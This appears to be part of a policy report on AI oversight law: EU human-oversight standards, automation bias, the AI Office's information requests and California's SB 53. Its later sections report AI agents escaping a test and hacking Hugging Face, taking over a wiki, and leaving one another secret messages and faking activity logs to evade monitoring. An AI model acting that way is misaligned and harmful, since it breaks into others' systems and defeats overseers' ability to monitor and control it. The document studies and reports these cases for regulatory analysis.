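| Heading in prEN 18229-3 | Words in the Act | What the clause would need to settle |
|---|---|---|
| "Reaction timeframe" | "effectively overseen" | How quickly a person must be able to act |
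| "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" | "when technically feasible" | What a provider does if the system acts too fast for anyone to step in |
| "Overload and conflict" | "effectively overseen", "necessary support" | How much one person can oversee |
| "Testing for automation bias" | "remain aware" | How to find out whether people trust the output too much |
| "Output interpretation support for designated persons" | "correctly interpret" | What the screen must explain |
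| "Disregard", "Override" and "Reverse" | The same three verbs | What each function has to do |
| "Safe state transition" | "come to a halt in a safe state" | What counts as safe, and how the system gets there |
| "Manual reviewer independence mechanisms" | "separately verified" | How to keep one reviewer from copying the other |

Several of these subjects do not appear in Article 14. The Act sets no deadline for intervening and never mentions overload. If the clauses under those headings set firm limits, the committee will have written the most practical parts of the duty.

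Infeasibility matters because AESIA's preferred solution does not always work. In one of the agency's examples, a doctor must approve or adjust every dose an insulin pump proposes. That works if the pump proposes doses only occasionally, but a pump that recalculated the dose every five minutes would need 288 approvals a day.

The committee puts disregarding, overriding and reversing in separate clauses, and engineers would have to support each one differently. In ordinary language, a recruiter disregards a score by judging the applicant without it, overrides a rejection by changing it to an interview, and reverses a rejection by undoing one the software has already sent. Reversing is the hardest to offer, because the employer may have already filled the post. The position of the controls also matters, because recruiters may seldom use an override button inside a menu, just as participants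 in the consent pop-up experiment rarely went past the first page.

The draft sorts oversight measures into three kinds, which in everyday terms look like this:

- **Retrospective review:** a manager checks a sample of last month's rejections.
- **Alert-triggered intervention:** the software flags a case it is unsure about, and a person steps in.
- **Continuous monitoring:** an operator watches the system as it works, as someone might in the control room of a power grid.

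AESIA doesn't particularly recommend retrospective review for high-risk uses, and the Dutch data protection authority told Uber that a person should have reviewed its suspensions first. It is unclear from the heading whether the committee means review after the software produces its output or after the decision takes effect. If it means the second, a vendor could follow the standard and still leave its customers in breach of the GDPR, particularly because, since the SCHUFA judgment, a score can itself count as the automated decision.

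The draft's section on measures that deployers carry out also has a heading on "limitations on residual risk". This suggests some cap on how much risk a provider may leave for deployers to manage, which would partly answer Gardhouse and colleagues.

The number of pages on each topic gives a rough idea of priorities. Biometric identification gets about two pages. Automation bias gets less than one, covering both awareness and testing, although it affects every system that gives people recommendations.

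### Overload: an invented example

Nobody can judge a limit on overload without doing some arithmetic. The following example is invented and takes nothing from the draft standard.

A university uses software to detect cheating in online exams, which is a high-risk use. During a four-hour exam, the software raises 480 alerts. An invigilator needs three minutes per alert to watch the clip, check whether the student has permission to leave the desk, and decide. Three invigilators are on duty, and each has 200 minutes for this work after breaks and technical problems.

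The work needed is alerts × minutes per review, and the time available is staff × minutes each:

| Arrangement | Alerts | Minutes needed | Minutes available | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three invigilators | 480 | 1,440 | 600 | 240% |
| Three invigilators, software set to raise fewer alerts | 200 | 600 | 600 | 100% |
| Eight invigilators | 480 | 1,440 | 1,600 | 90% |

In the first arrangement, the invigilators can either spend 75 seconds on each alert or review 200 properly and ignore 280. Most students therefore get a hurried review or none, even though the university has formally assigned trained people with full authority to overrule the software.

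Raising fewer alerts gives the available staff a manageable workload, but the 280 missing alerts will include some real cheating. The average also doesn't show the busy periods. Suppose 80 of the 200 remaining alerts arrive in the last half hour. Reviewing them takes 240 minutes, but the three invigilators have only 90 between them, so 50 alerts are still waiting when the exam ends. The team would need another 50 minutes to clear them.

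That delay does no harm if the software only files a report for the examiner, but if it locks the student out until someone has checked, the student loses the exam. A sensible rule on overload would therefore need to cover reaction time as well as total workload.

A vendor can't do this calculation for its customers because it doesn't know how many staff they have. But it could state a limit in its instructions, in this case about 66 alerts per invigilator per exam. The university could then plan around that number, and an inspector could check against it.

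### The international draft

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, are preparing a text on the same subject. Their draft, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (ISO/IEC 42105, 2025), went to a twelve-week ballot on 24 November 2025. It is also sold, from €74.40 according to its German listing.

The international text, 42105, offers guidance to organisations of every type across the whole life of an AI system. The European text, prEN 18229-3, also contains requirements and mainly addresses sellers. A bank that buys credit-scoring software might therefore get more help from 42105 in organising its own staff. But 42105 has less legal force, because following it would bring no presumption of conformity.

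The ISO/IEC draft extends an earlier ISO/IEC specification, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which covers what an operator can observe about a system's state, how control passes from the machine to a person, and what that transfer requires. Someone who takes over from an automated system first has to work out what it was doing, and this time counts towards the reaction time.

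Lawyers once expected international standards to play a larger part. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) compared the proposed Act with ISO/IEC drafts that were then meant to fulfil its requirements, but the oversight standard now on course for citation is European.

### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Competence, authority and a good override button help only if people notice when the AI system is wrong. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues (2023), in which forty clinicians checked MRI scans for ruptures of the anterior cruciate ligament in the knee. Each clinician worked both with and without AI, so the researchers could compare the same person's performance under both conditions. Of the errors the clinicians made with AI assistance, 45.5% were attributable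 to automation bias.

That figure is easy to misread because it is a share of errors, not of scans. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clinicians made 110 errors with the AI and that 50 of them, or 45.5%, came from wrongly trusting it. The percentage is the same whether the clinicians would have made 200 errors on their own, in which case the AI helped a great deal, or 80, in which case it did harm.

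The study does show that professional training doesn't protect people from automation bias. The participants were clinicians doing clinical work, yet a large share of their mistakes came from following the software. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, concludes that Article 14 "anticipates and cannot prevent" this failure. That conclusion is too strong to rest on one study of knee scans, which appeared before the EU adopted the Act and so did not test a product designed to meet Article 14.

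Recruiters may do worse than the clinicians because they get little of the feedback that might teach them when to distrust the software. A surgeon who operates on the knee can discover that the scan reading was wrong, but nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

Bauer also argues that the ability to step in declines when the system works well. Simple arithmetic supports this. If software is wrong once in 200 cases, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.5% of the time, and an employer who judged reviewers by their results would rate this one excellent.

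### Can anyone test it?

This leads to Bauer's serious objection to the whole duty, which is that Article 14 demands a capability, while a regulator can observe only whether an employer followed procedure by assigning someone and training them. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman et al., 2026) also counts human oversight among the Act's "hard-to-test concepts".

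Tao and colleagues examined 12 online tools that offer to check whether a company complies with the Act. They ran six scenarios, including CV screening, through eight of the tools and collected 48 reports. The recommendations often repeated the legal duty instead of naming a control or a person responsible for it. Tao and colleagues warn that relying on such tools may create a "false sense of compliance". A small vendor that got a reassuring answer about its oversight arrangements would learn very little about whether its customers' recruiters catch errors.

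But a capability can be tested, and AESIA recommends doing so with a "forced error" mode, in which the software deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the employer can see who notices. In one of its examples, the system proposes an amount of aid that doesn't fit a family's income, and the official has to spot the error and correct it.

The size of such a test matters. The figures below are based on a test in which an employer plants errors, reviewers must catch 80% of them to pass, and catching one error doesn't affect the chance of catching another.

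| Share of errors the reviewer normally catches | Chance of passing with 10 planted errors | Chance of passing with 20 planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 96% |
| 70% | 38% | 24% |
| 50% | 5% | Under 1% |

Even a test with ten errors is enough to identify most reviewers who miss half of them. Distinguishing a fairly good reviewer from a very good one takes more errors. Either way, the test result is better evidence than an organisational chart or a training certificate.

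AESIA limits planted errors to test environments, because a planted error in live use could turn into a real one. The results probably overstate how well people catch errors in practice, since people look harder when they know they are being tested, and errors are much more frequent in a test than in normal use. An employer could also have a second person judge a random sample of real applications without seeing the software's score, then compare the outcomes.

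AESIA wants systems to log both the action the software proposed and the one the person took, which would let an inspector see how often reviewers disagree with the software. A low rate proves nothing by itself, but it would be hard to defend if reviewers also did poorly at catching planted errors.

The draft standard has a clause on testing for automation bias. Its heading doesn't specify whether the provider tests its own volunteers or the customer's staff, or whether there is a pass mark. A test on the provider's volunteers would be weak evidence of how a tired recruiter at a customer's office would use the system.

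Bauer's own solution is for providers to promise to pay if the human check fails, with the sum large enough to hurt them and so show that the check is real. Bauer considers this the only way to certify oversight, which overlooks tests with planted errors. Bauer also acknowledges that no court is known to have accepted the legal interest on which the larger promises depend. More plausibly, Bauer predicts that contracts will settle what counts as oversight, if anything does, until the high-risk rules apply in late 2027.

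### Can anyone oversee an AI agent?

Article 14 suits software that gives a person a recommendation and waits. It fits AI agents, which act with little supervision, less well. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14's drafters "naively" assumed that people can follow what a system is doing in real time and can halt or undo it. Agents may act faster than anyone can follow, several may work together, and people have a limited understanding of how agents reach decisions.

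Anthropic, an AI company, let its model Claude run an office vending machine for about a month. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock sensibly, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and the machine lost money. A human overseer approving the discounts one at a time might have found each of them reasonable, because the failure lay in the pattern. In a later trial with better models and oversight tools, including a second AI agent as "CEO", results improved at Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

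AI agents are not necessarily high-risk. Article 14 applies to an agent only when it serves a high-risk purpose, such as choosing whom to interview. For those uses, the Act already prohibits providers from selling an agent that nobody can oversee. Gardhouse and colleagues note that oversight can be expensive and can defeat the point of an agent, which is to work alone. This is true, but these drawbacks don't justify dropping the requirement, just as a machine's lost speed doesn't justify removing its brakes.

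Their objection to emergency switches is only partly convincing. They argue that someone must specify a switch's triggers in advance, which is impossible for an agent in unfamiliar situations. That applies to automatic switches, but Article 14 requires that a person be able to stop the system, and a person can press a button for a reason nobody foresaw, provided they notice the problem in time.

The "safe state" is a harder problem because, as Gardhouse and colleagues rightly note, it may be impossible to undo an agent's work once it has taken irreversible steps. An agent that has sent rejections to 300 of 500 applicants can't unsend them, and stopping it there leaves applicants treated differently depending on their place in the queue.

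The best reply is to decide in advance which steps an agent may take alone. Suppose a recruitment agent performs 2,000 actions a day, of which 40 are rejections and the rest are searches, notes and drafts that it can delete. If a person needs five minutes to approve each rejection, that takes 200 minutes a day, which one recruiter can manage, and the agent can do everything else at full speed. This wouldn't catch every bad pattern, since a biased search could shape the list before any rejection reaches the recruiter. Someone would also have to check periodically who never made the list.

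prEN 18229-3 at least has a heading for systems in which real-time intervention is infeasible, so the committee saw part of the problem coming. But designing such limits requires knowledge that a vendor may lack. A company that builds a recruitment agent on someone else's model has to explain the agent's limits to its customers, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act makes model developers disclose enough for that.

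## General-purpose AI models: the code of practice and the first information requests

A firm that builds a recruitment agent on someone else's model can explain the agent's limits only if the model's developer has explained the model. The EU AI Act has required developers to do so since August 2025. They must document a general-purpose model for the authorities and for firms that build on it, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they trained it on. The most advanced models may pose "systemic risks", which the European Commission describes as risks of large-scale harm, for example from cyberattacks or from losing control of an AI. Their developers must therefore also test the models, assess and reduce these risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay" and ensure an "adequate level" of cybersecurity.

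In the year before the AI Office could fine anyone, developers used a voluntary code, a set of guidelines and talks with the office to learn what officials expected.

### The code of practice

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code of practice, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, only 23 days before the duties began to apply. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have since confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to show compliance. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it has three chapters:

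| Chapter | Which developers it concerns | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | All | A form for documenting the model |
| Copyright | All | Practical ways to set up a copyright policy |
| Safety and Security | Only those whose models carry systemic risk | State-of-the-art practices for managing that risk |

Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies initially signed the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. Anthropic is also on the Commission's list. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". According to TechInformed, no Chinese company was on the first list.

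Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which was written for the few most advanced developers, and criticised the rest of the code for "overreach". It did not sign the chapters on transparency and copyright, which apply to all developers, so it has to show by other means that it meets those duties.

A signatory can point to the code instead of building its own case that it complies, which the Commission says reduces paperwork and increases legal certainty. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that signatories can also expect fewer requests for information than other developers. Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the code consistently. Because the code itself contains vague terms, this gives them some influence over what those terms come to mean.

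Signing the code of practice doesn't protect a company from the Commission's questions. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, and in autumn 2026 they were the two companies the Commission pressed for details about safety incidents.

### The guidelines and their thresholds

The guidelines of 18 July 2025 set out who has these duties, based mostly on how much computation went into training. The systemic-risk duties begin above 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a hundred times the threshold for a general-purpose model. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the higher threshold, or of learning that it will. The notification must include the estimate of computation and how it was made.

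A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. The Commission set the line at one third of the computation that went into the original model, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), and the company's duties then cover only its modification. The table applies these thresholds to invented language models:

| Case | Computation | Likely result |
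|---|---|---|
| A start-up trains a small model | 5 × 10²² | Below the threshold for a general-purpose model |
| A larger firm trains a model | 5 × 10²³ | General-purpose: documentation, copyright policy, training summary |
| A hospital adapts the larger firm's model | 1 × 10²² (2% of the original) | The hospital remains a customer |
| A software company adapts the same model heavily | 2 × 10²³ (40% of the original) | The company becomes a provider, for its changes only |
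| A leading laboratory trains a model | 3 × 10²⁵ | Systemic risk: notification and all the safety duties |

The one-third test applies only to companies that modify another developer's model. When the original developer keeps working on its own model, the Commission treats it as the same model from the main training run onwards. This reading is convenient for regulators, because a developer can't escape its safety duties by calling an update a new model.

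It may also be convenient for developers, because a company could argue that a version released in 2026 is still the model it sold in early 2025, and so has until August 2027 to comply. The company could not make this argument for a model from a fresh training run. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advises developers to work out which of their models the AI Office can already act on, and to write down why.

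### A year of talks

The Commission's official FAQ on general-purpose models is based partly on questions from webinar participants, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. According to one entry, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office's technical compliance dialogues were meant to improve how developers of the most advanced models assess and reduce systemic risks. Officials would use formal powers where the dialogues were not enough.

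Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the approach during that year as very cooperative. It also depended on the companies' cooperation. In May 2026 OpenAI was offering the Commission access to its technology, while access was not yet in sight in the talks with Anthropic, according to a Commission spokesperson quoted by KFGO. The model at issue was Anthropic's Mythos, which worried officials because it could carry out cyberattacks. The spokesperson said the Commission would make sure it got access after August "if needed", the privacy association IAPP reported.

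Many developers had published only cursory summaries of their training data, or none at all, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some may have been within their rights, since older models have until 2027 to comply, but the Commission had provided a form for the summary. It had also informally asked some developers about copyright, and a number of them didn't reply.

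### The first requests for information

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests.

Both companies told the Commission before they told the public. Officials said at a briefing reported by Euronext that they were in contact with the companies and would see whether to "follow up more formally". The Commission sent the formal requests on 24 August.

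| Date (2026) | Who received questions | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August | More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia | How they comply with EU copyright rules |
| 24 August | Some developers of the most advanced models | Protection of models against theft by people or AI, access for outside evaluators, use of outside safety recommendations, monitoring after release |
| October, according to press reports | OpenAI and Anthropic | The same safety subjects, after the companies' voluntary documents proved insufficient |
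| November | OpenAI and Anthropic | How many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards |

The copyright questions went to developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered the informal queries. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the recipients included companies in Asia, so developers that had not signed the code could still receive requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the AI Office had not written to every developer about safety because it had been in close dialogue with some of them for months.

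Mätzler adds that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions on Article 55 of the Act, which sets out their safety duties. The document was titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler considers misleading given its contents. "Simple" probably comes from EU competition law, where it describes a request that precedes a binding order to answer. Euractiv reports that a company that ignores the first request here can similarly receive another, and then risks a fine for not replying.

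It is unclear whether the October requests were new. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from the two companies after the cyberattacks, and Virkkunen described the AI Office's first requests in a speech the same day. The journalists may have learned the names of two companies that had received letters in August. The November questions were certainly additional. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission also asked about claims that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

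A request for information is not a finding that a company has broken the law. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure, lets the AI Office use its investigative powers before the European Commission opens proceedings. To fine a developer, the Commission must first send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond in writing. By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no formal proceedings, decision or fine against any developer of a general-purpose model.

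The procedural rules, which took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, show how much further the AI Office could go:

- It can order access to a model for testing, including its weights (the numbers that training produces) and its source code, and can ask for every level of access that the developer's own staff have.
- It can make the developer switch off logging, so that the company can't watch how officials test the model.
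- In urgent cases it can block a model from the market before proceedings open, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence points at first sight to a breach.

### What counts as a serious incident

OpenAI's own filings have started to shape the meaning of "serious incident", another open term. On 7 September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a serious incident report about a disused German wiki that the company's agents had taken over. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required one. The Act's definition covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A wiki full of agents' messages does not easily fit any of these categories.

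The code makes it less risky for a developer to report a doubtful case, because signatories agreed that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". It also covers more than the Act does, because signatories must take account of "near misses", a term that does not appear in the Act, when they identify risks and decide whether their safety measures are still good enough.

If other developers report similar episodes, the working definition of a serious incident will become broader than the one in the Act, without any ruling by a regulator. But one filing is weak evidence of a new practice. The Commission said only that it was examining the report. It has not said which article OpenAI filed under, when the report arrived, or whether it regards the episode as serious.

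### Does the Act apply to a model under test?

The incidents also raised a question that the code and guidelines had not prepared companies for. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service", though such work must still comply with other EU law. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

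Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). He thinks the legislators never imagined agents escaping from tests, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say a company put an agent into service when the agent escaped by accident.

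An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a different answer. "We won't enforce in the testing phase", the official said, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Scannell has the better case on the wording of the exemption. The exemption ends when someone places a model on the market or puts it into service, and a company does both deliberately. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its first use, for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the agent to break into Hugging Face. The official's test depends on effects, which the exemption does not mention.

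The limit on real-world testing helps the Commission less than it appears to, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data and check that the system complies. That describes a planned trial, such as a hospital trying out diagnostic software on consenting patients. A laboratory test that went wrong does not fit the definition, even though an agent inside another company's live systems is plainly operating in the real world.

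The Commission has firmer ground elsewhere in the Act:

- Developers must notify the Commission when they know that a model they are developing will reach the systemic-risk threshold, so at least one duty applies before any sale.
- Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use.
- Under the July 2025 guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run, so the time before release is part of it.

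The guidelines do not bind courts, so a court could still hold that these duties apply only if the model eventually reaches the market, and that a general exemption outweighs what other articles only imply.

A simpler fact, whether the models were already on sale, could matter more. Euronews reported that the incidents took place before the models were on the EU market, but The Next Web wrote that the two OpenAI models involved included the company's flagship. If customers in the EU could already use that model, it would be hard for OpenAI to invoke the exemption for work "prior to" its release, whatever the company was testing that day.

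Scholars had already argued about whether the research exemptions cover published models and code. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warned that researchers who publish either alongside their papers, on platforms including Hugging Face, may come under the Act. If that is right, the exemption's wording permits an odd result, in which a university group that deliberately uploads a small model could have duties that a large company doesn't have when its far more capable model gets out by accident.

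The AI Office can ask its questions without winning this argument, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have other models on the EU market, and their duties to secure those models and reduce their risks apply either way. A company can also answer questions about its security without conceding that the Act covers its tests. But the Commission would have to win the argument to fine a developer for the escape itself. If Scannell's reading prevailed, a developer could test its most dangerous model for months without any duty under the Act to contain it, though other laws would still apply. A non-profit organisation has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

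### How much can the AI Office do?

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026. Of these, 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to those two teams, the teams would have 110 people combined. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone, as Christoph reports.

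The staff also have more to do than the Act originally planned, because the July 2026 amendment gave them many AI systems to supervise as well as models. The Commission is still writing the procedure for cases about these systems. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, so an understaffed office could work slowly on a case without losing the right to fine.

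Campaigners want the Commission to act quickly. Before its powers took effect, researchers and civil society groups sent a letter urging it to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Touzet said only about 35 people were working on enforcement, and wanted them to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models.

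In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent a letter to EU leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They asked the Commission to follow its information requests by using the rest of its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk's summary, they also argued that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU needs the means to check those declarations, for example on computation and test results.

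The letter is right that this is a weakness. The main threshold for systemic risk is an amount of computation that the developer estimates, and a request for information produces more statements from the same company. Officials could test those claims only through an evaluation with access to the model. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for this work, and it can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, whose formal warnings can trigger an evaluation. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about the loss-of-control incidents and how well people can still monitor advanced models. Experts there told Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported, according to Euronews.

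The Commission has moved faster before. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it opened formal proceedings against X within months of the duties taking effect, although it fined nobody in the first year. Christoph argues that platforms took the rules more seriously once they saw these proceedings. But the team behind those cases was larger and had years of experience with competition law. Enforcement has also become politically riskier. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a separate competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences.

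Developers would like a bigger role in writing the rules. In September 2026, while regulators were still gathering facts about the hacks, leading companies including Google DeepMind and Anthropic were pushing for industry-led safety standards and more coordination on the pace of development, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*.

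## California's frontier AI law and companies' own safety frameworks

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires each large developer to publish its own plan for preventing catastrophes, and a developer that departs from its plan breaks the law. Some of the developers that want a bigger part in writing Europe's safety standards therefore already write much of the rule that binds them in California. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

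Companies had about three months to prepare, with little official guidance. Legislators had considered letting the Attorney General make rules under the law, but the final text only has the state's Department of Technology send recommendations to the Legislature, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California's SB 53*. New York's hiring law had a city department to define its terms, and California's rules on automated decisions had a privacy regulator. Under SB 53, the companies that have to comply do most of the defining.

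### How a company's plan becomes binding

California State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a kill switch. Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 started from what companies were already doing. Several had promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, and Wiener's office said in a press release that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments".

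The full duties apply to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. It must write, publish and implement a "frontier AI framework". The law lists subjects the framework must cover, such as the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's abilities dangerous, but lets the developer set those thresholds. Committee staff at the California State Assembly noted in an analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards".

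A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered. The same penalty applies to a developer that doesn't publish a framework, misleads the public about its compliance or fails to report a serious incident. Only the Attorney General can seek these penalties, and must do so in court.

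Suppose two developers release the same model without testing whether it can hack into computer networks. One has broken the law because its framework promises that test before every release. The other's framework promises only "appropriate evaluations", and it can argue that it judged none to be necessary, so the developer that made the clearer promise is more likely to be penalized.

Large developers have some choice over when they report to the state. They must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, either every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they specify, according to the office's page on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

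The legislators defined two terms themselves. One is catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

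A critical safety incident, which a developer must report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, is any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person is hurt or dies as a result;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and a person is hurt or dies as a result;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

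### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public argument about SB 53 came five weeks after it took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on its Preparedness Framework, the document OpenAI uses to sort models by risk. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that OpenAI had promised not to release a "high" model without first putting safeguards in place.

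The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken this promise and therefore the law. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had safeguards against people misusing the model for hacking, including automated monitoring. The dispute was about separate safeguards meant to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

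| | When the extra safeguards apply | Did GPT-5.3-Codex need them? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, in Nolan's account | When a model poses a high cybersecurity risk | In dispute |
| Midas Project's reading | A "high" rating for cybersecurity is enough | Yes, before release |
| OpenAI's reading | Only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods | No, because it lacked that autonomy |

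The rule allowed both readings because its trigger is broader than its purpose. The trigger is hacking skill, but the safeguards are meant for a model that pursues something its developer doesn't want, and such a model is mostly dangerous if it can work for a long time without anyone watching. The trigger supports the Midas Project's reading, though the purpose makes OpenAI's addition of a second condition understandable.

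OpenAI conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if it was, OpenAI should have settled the meaning before the release.

The watchdog has the stronger argument. OpenAI could have written both conditions into its safety framework, but it announced the second one in the same document that explained why its new model did not meet it. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, because the drafter could have avoided the problem. No court has decided whether to treat safety frameworks the same way, but the reasoning fits them well.

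OpenAI's reading also depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy, which is hard to check. OpenAI said the model had shown none in "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But it has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks alone.

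OpenAI treated the two conditions differently. It wrote in its report on the model that it had no definitive evidence of "high" hacking capability but would apply the safeguards anyway. It had no definitive evidence on autonomy either, but there it assumed the ability was absent and did not apply the extra safeguards. In this case OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, and decided whether the facts met it.

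The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has not publicly said which reading it prefers.

### The incidents of summer 2026

The law's definition of a critical safety incident had its first real trial in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The public learned about the hack from Hugging Face and OpenAI. Mission Local reported that SB 53 also did not cover the other incidents that AI companies disclosed that summer. Nor did it cover the takeover of a German wiki by OpenAI's agents in May, which press reports made public and OpenAI reported to the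 European Commission.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the state could reach this answer. Nobody was hurt, so only the category about deception could apply, and it has three parts that an incident must meet all at once:

1. The model must deceive its developer. In July it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every means available to solve the task.
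2. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, so this part is arguably met.
3. The incident must show materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest part to meet, because the hack did little financial damage and injured no one.

The case for a report has become stronger since Snow spoke. In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation conducted with access from OpenAI. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks much like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring.

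The third part is also closer to being met than it first seems. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control. The July incident was a small-scale example of both. Whether a small example "demonstrates" a greater risk of a large one is a matter of judgement, but it is hard to think of better evidence short of an actual catastrophe.

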